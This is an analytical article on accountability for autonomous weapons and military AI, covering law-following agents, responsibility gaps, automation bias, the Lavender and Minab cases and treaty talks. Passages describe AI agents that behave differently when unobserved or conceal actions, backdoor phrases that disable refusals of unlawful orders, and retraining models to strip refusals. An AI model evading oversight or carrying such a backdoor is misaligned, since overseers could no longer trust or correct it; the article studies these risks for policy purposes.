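The article compares a henchman to the "bad man" of Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, who looks at the law only to work out what will happen to him if he breaks it. A soldier restrained only by fear of prison is the same kind of man. The article calls for agents that act as if the law were binding whether or not anyone is watching. Its aim is therefore to build a substitute for conscience, which restrained some people in these experiments and surveys when fear could not have.

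They also want proof that AI agents follow the law before the government uses them, and suggest that Congress could withhold funding until officials provide that proof through a specified test. They don't think punishment afterwards is enough, because immunity protects officials and an agent may conceal what it did. They accept that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced agent reliably obey any set of rules.

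### Who writes the refusal, who checks it and who can remove it

An agent that follows the law has to follow someone's reading of it. If it accepts the Justice Department's opinions, a secret memo like the one on the boat strikes could make it stop refusing, with no change to its software. If it relies on its own reading, a program could overrule the government's lawyers, and in practice the company that trained it would have a say in military decisions. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether requiring agents to follow the law would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch. Soldiers face the same problem, but they may resolve it in different ways, while agents trained alike would probably all resolve it the same way.

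*Law-Following AI* quotes a suggestion that, in a constitutional crisis, military AI should either follow its best interpretation of the law or stay out and leave the crisis to human troops. Staying out would prevent the murder on the bridge, but it would also keep the AI agents from defending an elected government against a coup.

In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over who may limit how the military uses them. Anthropic would not allow the department to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use but wanted the models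 for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

The department has a fair point that voters did not elect Anthropic. But "all lawful purposes" lets the government decide what is lawful, which gives no protection when the unlawful order comes from the top. Anthropic's limits would not have provided that protection either, because they ruled out only two uses, one of which can be legal. One company's limit also restrains an army only until a competitor offers a similar model without it.

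Checking an agent is difficult even for an honest inspector. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could know that an agent obeys the law as carefully when unobserved as it does in a test, or that it has no backdoor, a secret phrase that stops it from refusing unlawful orders. Trial and error would almost never find one. If the phrase is five words from a list of 10,000, there are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, possibilities, and an inspector who tried a billion would have a one in 100 billion chance of finding it. The inspector would instead need to examine how the model was trained and who had access to it, and an army may well classify both.

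A small team with access to the model could also retrain it not to refuse, as researchers have repeatedly done with models that anyone can download. The president in the story of the bus would then need a few engineers willing to change a file instead of SEALs willing to commit murder. The engineers might make the change months earlier, without knowing what it was for.

Those engineers can go to prison, though, and *Law-Following AI* considers making it an offence to knowingly possess or use an agent that is not law-following. Such a law would restore the fear of punishment where the machine is weakest. But it would have the same problems as the threat of a court-martial, because the engineers would be working in secret for the person most able to protect them.

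## Whether anyone can be punished for what an autonomous weapon does

An engineer who secretly removes the safeguards that prevent a weapon from carrying out criminal attacks can go to prison if he is caught. Prosecutors have a harder case when nobody has tampered with the weapon and it kills people nobody meant to kill. A soldier who fired the same shots would at least have to explain herself. When no soldier fires, the threat of punishment restrains nobody unless it falls on the people who built or launched the weapon.

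Some philosophers think it would often be unfair to punish any of those people. A wrongful killing that no person can fairly be blamed for is called a responsibility gap.

### A lift that teaches itself

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias traced the problem to machines that learn. He held that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer who sells a machine with a manual hands control to the buyer, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If someone gets hurt, the buyer is responsible if the machine behaved as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it didn't.

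A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined an office lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Machines that learn by trial and error must make some errors, so Matthias did not regard such failures as mere bad workmanship.

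An army can avoid this version of the gap by freezing a weapon's software before deployment, which it has to do anyway for its tests to be of much use. But the weapon can still end up in a situation that nobody tested.

### Sparrow's process of elimination

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the best-known argument about war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not misidentified them. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers everyone a court might try:

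- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the aircraft really makes its own choices, they no longer control it, just as parents don't control children who have left home.
- **The commander** resembles a gunner, who is responsible for shells that land off target. But this aircraft chooses its own targets, and the more freely it does so, the less fair it is to punish her for its choice.
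- **The machine** can't suffer, so nothing anyone does to it is punishment. If engineers built one that suffered as people do, sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow thinks it is wrong for an army to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it. He calls this accountability the least we owe our enemies, and says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that in any war some accidents are nobody's fault.

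He compares such weapons to child soldiers. Sending a child assassin may be a more reliable way to kill someone than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the commander doesn't fully control the child, and the child is too young to blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. They say that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Anyone who hands a weapon to a child is negligent, and they think anyone who deploys a half-competent machine is too.

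Their reply is convincing when an army launches a weapon it knows to be unfit, but less so when the weapon has passed every reasonable test. Sparrow's own example requires a machine that has its own reasons for breaking the rules, and current weapons are far from that. He concedes that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray. According to the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike, operators chose the petrol station, so a prosecutor could begin with them.

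### One fault and four states of mind

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, makes a legal version of the argument that doesn't depend on machines having motives. A weapon can carry out a criminal act, such as killing people who are surrendering, but it can't have the guilty state of mind that a crime also requires. So a court must ask what the people who made or used the weapon knew and intended.

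Heller offers a useful example. An autonomous weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen, who are normally civilians under the law of armed conflict. Whether the officer who launched it is guilty of a war crime depends on her state of mind:

| Her state of mind | Is she guilty? | A soldier with a rifle in a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: she wanted the police dead and used the fault to kill them | Yes | He recognises the police and shoots them |
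| Knowledge: she was virtually certain that the weapon would attack them | Yes | He fires into a crowd, certain that he will hit police |
| Recklessness: she knew that it might attack them and launched it anyway | Sometimes, under customary law, but the International Criminal Court usually requires intent and knowledge | He knows the men may be police and doesn't check |
| Honest mistake: she believed it could tell the uniforms apart | No, even if she was grossly careless | He honestly takes the police for soldiers |

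Heller adds a programmer who tested the software and knew about the fault. He thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime even though the officer is innocent. This may be optimistic, because aiding a crime normally requires someone else to commit one, and the officer hasn't. A prosecutor could argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through the officer, but would still have to show that the programmer knew about more than the software's difficulty recognising uniforms. The programmer may not have known that the army would use the weapon near a police station.

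The programmer may also have reported the fault, and the report may have stayed in a procurement office. If so, he gave fair warning, and the officer, who never saw it, made an honest mistake. Because guilt depends on what each person actually knew, everyone involved has a reason not to find out too much. Heller answers that an officer could hardly plead ignorance if she kept using a weapon that had already behaved unpredictably. That is true, but that liability protects only people who encounter the weapon after its first known failure.

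### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish, even if they didn't order or want them. It doesn't fill the gap, because it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine, which has no guilty state of mind, can't commit one.

Human Rights Watch lists obstacles that would remain even if courts ignored this one. The commander might not know what the weapon was about to do, and she can't punish the weapon. She might also lack effective control, because the weapon acts too fast for her to stop it or the enemy has jammed the radio link.

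Heller agrees that a machine is not a subordinate, but points out that its operators and programmers are. If one of them knowingly uses the weapon to commit a war crime, his commander is liable in the usual way. Prosecutors may not need to identify the culprit. In 2006, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, that it is enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the superior's control. The appeals judges later overturned his conviction. The head of a software company could be liable for his programmers on a similar basis. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* also looks to the chain of command to solve Sparrow's problem.

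However, none of this helps when everyone has made an honest mistake, because the commander then has no crime to prevent or punish.

What a commander must know is also disputed. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cyber weapons, contrasts two standards. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers military commanders who "should have known" about their subordinates' crimes. In the case of the Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges rejected that standard under their own statute and required information that had actually put the superior on notice. They also held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice".

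Weapons that fail at a known rate make this problem worse. Suppose each of 200 guns has a one in 1,000 chance per day of shooting a policeman by mistake. Over 100 days their commander should expect about 20 such shootings (200 × 100 × 0.001), and at least one is almost certain, though any given gun is unlikely to make this mistake on any given day. It isn't obvious whether she "knows" that she will kill policemen. A general who sends 20,000 soldiers to war can also be fairly sure that a few of them will commit murder, and courts don't convict him for that alone.

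Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same model. It should if they run the same software, because when one robot misidentifies a police uniform, the others will probably make the same mistake. A soldier's crime is much weaker evidence of what other soldiers will do. Command responsibility could therefore be stricter for machines than for people in this respect, provided courts first found a way to apply it when the subordinate is a machine that cannot commit a crime.

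### A gap that soldiers leave too

Heller doesn't deny that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people without anyone being guilty, but he replies that soldiers already do. A bomber crew may aim at a military base and the wind may carry some bombs into houses. A soldier may destroy an ambulance he honestly takes for a tank. Neither the crew nor the soldier has committed a war crime. So the question for Heller is whether machines will make such errors more often than people do.

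Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers at a set of checkpoints wrongfully kill 40 civilians a year, 30 by honest mistake and 10 criminally. Autonomous guns replace the soldiers and wrongfully kill 20 a year, all because of unknown faults. The share of deaths for which nobody is guilty has risen from 75 to 100 per cent, but the number of such deaths has fallen from 30 to 20. Heller would say that the accountability gap has shrunk. Sparrow could answer that the army now uses a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame, which is what he objects to. Heller's argument is stronger for anyone who mainly wants fewer civilians to die.

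But Heller treats the number of honest mistakes as depending only on how well people and machines perceive the world. It also depends on how careful people are, and fear of an inquiry can make them more careful. His comparison also covers only war crimes. Under American military law, killing through culpable negligence is involuntary manslaughter, so a soldier who shoots carelessly risks punishment even when he believes he is shooting at the enemy. If nobody holds careless officers and programmers to the same standard, replacing the soldier with an autonomous weapon widens the accountability gap.

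### From the trigger to the launch

The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) suggests that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon. Whether the threat of punishment would restrain her as well as it restrains a soldier depends on the kind of killing it must prevent.

For planned crimes, the threat of punishment may work better on the person who launches the weapon, because she decides at a desk, without a dead friend beside her or a car speeding towards her. Heller also expects an order to commit a war crime to leave traces in the weapon's system. But a massacre by machine needs far fewer people, so there are fewer who might refuse to take part for fear of punishment.

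Carelessness is harder to deter this way. A soldier who worries about an inquiry can keep checking the target's uniform until she fires. The officer can act on the same worry only before launch, when the danger to the policemen is at most a line in a risk assessment. But the officer's care can save more people, because one afternoon of testing with police uniforms could save everyone the fault would have killed.

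The number of people involved also weakens the threat. Critics say that programmers, testers, buyers and officers will all blame one another. Heller replies that the number may help, because a court needs only one person who knew. Suppose five people worked on the weapon, and each has a 10 per cent chance that prosecutors can prove he knew about the fault. If these chances are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance of proving it against at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵). That may satisfy Sparrow's demand that someone answer for the deaths, but each of the five still faces only a 10 per cent risk. This is well below the 30 per cent at which Paternoster thought a risk begins to affect behaviour, whereas a lone soldier with a 41 per cent chance of conviction would be above it.

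Prosecutors can therefore close the responsibility gap in a particular case without having deterred anyone beforehand. Conviction rates for soldiers are low, so the real risk of punishment for an officer or programmer is unlikely to be near 10 per cent.

### Making the state pay

One way to avoid the problem of guilt is to hold the state responsible instead of a person. According to Malik and colleagues, the law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" for this purpose. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation. Malik and colleagues note that international law already treats the conduct of a state's armed forces as the state's own, whoever or whatever carried it out.

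Whether this would restrain an army depends on the size of the payments and who makes them. Suppose the uniform fault kills ten policemen a year and would cost $2 million to correct. If the army owes $50,000 for each death, correcting the fault saves it $500,000 a year and it recovers the cost in four years. At $1 million per death, it recovers the cost in about ten weeks. But if the money comes from the treasury, the officers who chose the weapon may hardly notice.

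Human Rights Watch thinks that compensation without proof of fault would not deter anyone. But large and nearly certain payments from the army's own budget would discourage carelessness by giving the army a reason to test its weapons. They probably would not deter deliberate killing, because a government that wants the policemen dead can treat the payments as part of the cost of the war.

The victims also need a court that will hear them. Human Rights Watch reported in 2015 that the US military is immune from lawsuits over wartime combat, acts in foreign countries and probably its choice of weapons, and that manufacturers that follow the government's specifications are largely immune too. Until a legislature changes such rules, payments to victims will depend on the military's goodwill and will do little to restrain it.

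### Punishing carelessness

Criminal negligence is more promising because an officer could not escape liability simply by not knowing about a fault in the weapon. A prosecutor would have to show only that a reasonable officer would have discovered the fault.

Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to bridges to explain how to divide the blame. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses because someone drives a seven-ton lorry over it, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are responsible. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a sound bridge, nobody is to blame.

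The same reasoning applies to the policemen. If the army has approved the weapon only for areas without police, an officer who launches it in a town is like the lorry driver, and a programmer who skipped the uniform tests is like the builder. If everyone met a demanding standard and the weapon still failed, Simpson and Müller accept that nobody deserves blame, as long as the standard distributed the risk fairly.

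The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that this reasoning would also excuse soldiers. If a soldier in a battalion better trained than any before it committed a war crime, nobody would excuse the crime because the battalion had stayed within its tolerance level. The objection is sound for soldiers, who choose to commit their crimes, and would be for machines that could choose as people do, but it doesn't apply to a gun that can't tell two uniforms apart.

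A negligence law could also apply before anyone died. A government could make it an offence to launch a weapon outside the conditions in which engineers had tested it. Investigators could compare the launch record with the test record, without needing a witness to a killing or proof of what anyone knew. Punishment would be more certain than in most war crimes cases, provided someone outside the army held both records. Of the proposals, this one seems most likely to make officers more careful.

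Some writers would go further and punish the commander for any wrongful killing by her weapons, however careful she had been. The Gradient reports the legal scholar John Danaher's suggestion that this might make commanders use such weapons judiciously. But it would also punish officers for faults they could not have found, which is the injustice Sparrow warned of. More people could die if officers, to avoid punishment, sent soldiers to do a job that a machine would have done with fewer mistakes. Danaher himself worries that the public's wish to punish someone will produce scapegoats.

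### Disciplining the machine

Two articles challenge Sparrow's claim that punishing a machine is pointless. *Punishing Robots* accepts that retribution is impossible against a machine that can't suffer, but argues that this matters little if punishment can serve its other purposes. Engineers can still switch the machine off or retrain it.

More surprisingly, the article argues that a machine can be deterred, because one that works towards a goal will avoid whatever makes the goal harder to reach, whether or not it feels anything. If it is ordered to clear a house of armed opponents without killing more than three unarmed people, it will try to avoid killing any early on, because each death leaves it fewer options later. Alternatively, a commander could tell it that if any unarmed person dies, there is a 90 per cent chance that a reviewer will declare the mission a failure.

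Both orders have gaps. According to a footnote in the article, a machine that has cleared three of four rooms without a death might throw grenades into the last one if only three civilians are inside. Under the 90 per cent rule, a machine that has killed one unarmed person loses nothing more by killing others, and a soldier who has already shot one prisoner is in much the same position.

The Gradient's article proposes "machine guilt", an internal state that registers a wrong and its seriousness, and makes the machine revise its view of similar situations. Criticism or punishment would trigger it. But according to the article, engineers could make the machine respond to simply being told that it had done wrong, so punishment isn't necessary. That leaves retraining, which would happen only after the policemen were dead.

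Punishing machines might still satisfy people. The Gradient describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie, secretly controlled by researchers, wrongly told people they had lost a game. About 65 per cent of them held the robot accountable to some degree, but none thought a vending machine would be accountable. An army could exploit this reaction by publicly scrapping an autonomous gun while the officers who deployed it kept their posts.

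Threatening a machine's goals can restrain the machine, but the commander sets those goals. If he wants the people in the house dead, he can leave the condition about unarmed people out of the order, and only a threat to him could give him a reason to include it.

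## Whether accountability makes people who supervise machines careful

Most governments that want rules for autonomous weapons propose to have a responsible person supervise the machine. At the checkpoint, this might be an officer in a bunker whose screen shows the car, the words "probable bomb" and a button she must press before the gun can fire. If she kills a family, investigators have someone to question. But the prospect of being questioned protects families only if it makes her look at the car before she presses the button.

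The officer may not look, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't warn about it. The officer makes an error of commission if she approves the shot although she can see a child on the back seat.

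### Answering for accuracy or for speed

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces errors among people using an automated aid in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Volunteers did a simplified flying task on a computer, with an aid that was usually right. The researchers told some of them that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Volunteers made fewer errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not if they expected to answer for their speed or how well they tracked a moving target.

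An officer whose superiors count how many targets she approves in a day is accountable to them, but that accountability gives her no reason to check the targets.

The result was weaker among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. The prospect of an interview with a researcher may also add little motivation for pilots who already think about crashing.

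In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of several decades of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think hardest when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed person whose opinion they don't know. It also helps if that person has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and will judge how they decided rather than how things turned out. People who know what their audience wants tend to agree with it, and those who learn only after committing themselves that they are accountable tend to spend their effort defending what they did.

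War meets few of these conditions. The officer in the bunker usually knows what her commander wants, especially on the first day of an offensive. The law does judge how she decided, given the information she had at the time, but an inquiry normally opens only if the outcome is bad. If she approves 50 targets without checking them and all 50 happen to be legitimate, her method is unlikely to be investigated.

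No one in these experiments faced prison, and few of the experiments involved machines. Wilkins notes in an Arizona State University thesis that most research on accountability concerns how people deal with other people.

### Cadets and civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed their own side's or an enemy's. Most then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, people with a little tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

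Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds and civilians in 9 per cent, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for other differences.

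The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians were doing little better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The groups still responded differently to advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the researchers can't show that military training caused the difference. They also surveyed the civilians three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

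Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. The figure is probably much too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the paper counts 516. So it apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and treats her as averse to the algorithm for keeping her answer.

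This experiment didn't vary accountability, and nobody answered for a mistake. The cadets got a tiny amount of course credit for finishing. If they were more careful than civilians, fear of punishment wasn't the reason. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had been tested extensively. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, which matter more in the best-documented case from a real war.

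### Seconds per target

However frightened of an inquiry a supervisor is, she can check only what she has time for. If *k* people each work *h* hours a day and have to review *N* targets, the average time for each target in seconds is

t = 3,600 × h × k / N

Ten officers working eight hours each could spend almost five minutes on each of 1,000 targets. If a proper check takes an hour, they could check 80 and would have to approve or reject the other 920 without reviewing them.

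In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army's Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. According to the magazine, officers mainly checked that the target was a man, and the army had accepted the system's lists after a sample showed that they were right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked wrongly.

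The Israeli army replied that Lavender is only a database and that analysts must independently verify each target. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the early reports that people spent only seconds reviewing each target were probably wrong. They also think the system's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required.

Lack of time can't fully explain why the officer spent only 20 seconds on each target, even if his account is accurate. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes. In an eight-hour shift he could have spent nearly ten minutes on each, unless he had other work. If he didn't, it's more likely that his superiors had asked for no more than a glance. Checking all 37,000 names for two hours each would have taken 100 officers about three months. An army at war could spare those officers, though it might refuse to.

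Both sides agree that a person was involved between the list and the bombing, but they disagree about what that person did. An outsider would need the army's records to find out.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

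American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, and recommends targets and weapons. Military Times reports that the system also used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. A drafted justification could undermine the kind of accountability that Lerner and Tetlock found most useful. A reviewer who has to give reasons for her decision can use the ones the software wrote, without having thought of any herself.

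American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By March 11 they had hit 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an average of about 460 a day. These figures don't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work at once and armies prepare target lists long before a war.

The school was one of those old entries. Its site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the main American target database still listed it as military. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. So the military had almost seven years to correct the entry. It also had a procedure for checking the intelligence behind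 a target, but it was optional, and nobody has confirmed that anyone used it.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials involved in it described the findings to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's account. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to settle the targets.

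If that account is right, the staff made an error of omission, because they thought the software was checking the data and took the lack of an alarm as reassurance. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the strike. The company thought that checking the data was the staff's job.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials who said that people had fed the system stale data. This doesn't contradict Bloomberg's account, since trusting software to do something it wasn't built for is a human mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, as saying that humans made the final decision on what to attack. Nobody has shown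 otherwise, but human control over that decision didn't prevent the strike on the school.

More than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of the Pentagon's probe, according to an Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A UN fact-finding mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. People who review targets in the next war will know that this strike had few public consequences.

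### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also fall too heavily on the last person to operate the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with limited control takes the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

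One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Elish accepts that they made mistakes, but argues that blaming the crash on pilot error overlooks how the automation, by doing most of the flying, had left them out of practice and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

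An officer who approves targets in 20 seconds would be in much the same position. She could be punished for a mistake that she had little chance of catching. Besides being unfair, this would do little to make her careful. Let *p₀* be her chance of punishment if she approves targets without looking and *p₁* her chance if she checks them properly. Let *f* be the severity of the punishment and *c* what checking costs her in effort and in her commander's impatience. If she cares only about herself, she checks when

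(p₀ − p₁) × f > c

Only the difference between the two chances matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the punishment is five years in prison:

| Situation | Chance if she doesn't look | Chance if she checks | What checking saves her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has time and good information | 10% | 2% | 0.4 years, or about five months |
| She takes the blame whatever she does | 10% | 9% | 0.05 years, or about 18 days |
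| Almost nobody is ever punished | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.004 years, or about a day and a half |

The officer in the second row is far more frightened than the one in the third, but neither has much reason to check. An army can therefore make accountability work better without changing the penalty, by giving an officer more time, a second source of information and the power to say no.

An officer who sees her job as confirming what the computer has found may also feel little responsibility for the deaths that result. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that military decision aids could weaken their users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability.

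An army could avoid these problems by testing supervisors with planted false targets, such as a file that lists a school as a naval base, instead of waiting for someone to die. Airport security software already tests screeners this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If 10 of every 1,000 files were false, a careful reviewer who caught 80 per cent of them would wrongly approve about two, while someone who approved everything would approve all ten. Careless reviewers would almost certainly be caught, and the certainty of being caught is the deterrent that research supports best. The planted files would have to resemble real mistakes, though, and someone who doesn't benefit from fast approvals would have to run the test.

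### What governments have agreed

The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It doesn't define "appropriate", so an officer may exercise that judgement when launching the weapon, hours before it picks a target. People who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many targets one person may handle.

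States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle is hard to fault as a statement of law, but a government can comply with it by writing an officer's name on a form, without giving her the time or information to check anything.

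Some officials and organizations want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said before this November's review conference in Geneva that objects can't "be held accountable when things go wrong", according to Common Dreams. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots warned that autonomous weapons would erode accountability. They called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a ban on some of these weapons and controls on the rest. The Red Cross wants to prohibit those that are unpredictable or that target people directly.

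After a week of talks that ran into the early hours of November 21, states agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). An expert group will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

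The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", and that the United States had helped weaken earlier drafts. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining was private, but the final wording fits this account.

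In 2023 Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while the United States voted for it. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that at the previous review conference, in 2021, the American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text, which it thought would clarify what the law already requires and encourage responsible behaviour. Russia, the magazine reported, traditionally doesn't want to commit itself in advance. The American argument has some merit, because existing law already forbids bombing a school through carelessness, but that law did not lead anyone to check the file on Minab.

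A treaty on autonomous weapons might not have done so either. The missile flew to coordinates that people had approved, so it was not an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions, and neither was Maven. The strike in Minab would have satisfied a rule that keeps a human in charge of every attack.

### Certifying the weapon instead

Heller thinks "meaningful human control", the phrase many treaty supporters use, is the wrong goal because it relies on the judgement of people who are biased, tired and under stress. He prefers "meaningful human certification", in which people would establish before a weapon is used that it can comply with the law, without having to supervise each attack. Accountability would then fall mainly on the people who test and approve the weapon.

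Testers have much more time than supervisors. Twenty testers working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks spend 40,000 hours. If the weapon then carries out 37,000 attacks, that is over an hour per attack, compared with the Israeli officer's 20 seconds. Testers can also repeat an experiment, ask a colleague and put their doubts in writing. Before anyone dies, an inspector can judge their work by whether they ran the right tests, which is close to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend.

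American policy already contains some of this. Under the directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before they enter service, although the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The review is weakened because the government that wants the weapon also certifies it. A tester whose department has spent billions on a drone knows that his superiors want it to pass, and people in that position tend to give the answer their superiors want.

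Certification also can't account for facts that change later. Testers could have found that Maven worked as Palantir intended, and the school would still have been in the database as a naval base. An army would also need to certify the data and set an expiry date for that certification. For example, it could bar strikes on any fixed target that a named analyst hadn't checked against recent images within the past 90 days. If the American target list had 5,500 such entries and each check took an hour, 50 analysts working eight hours a day could check them all in about two weeks. Each analyst would have had time to notice a playground, and an inspector could later question the one who missed it.
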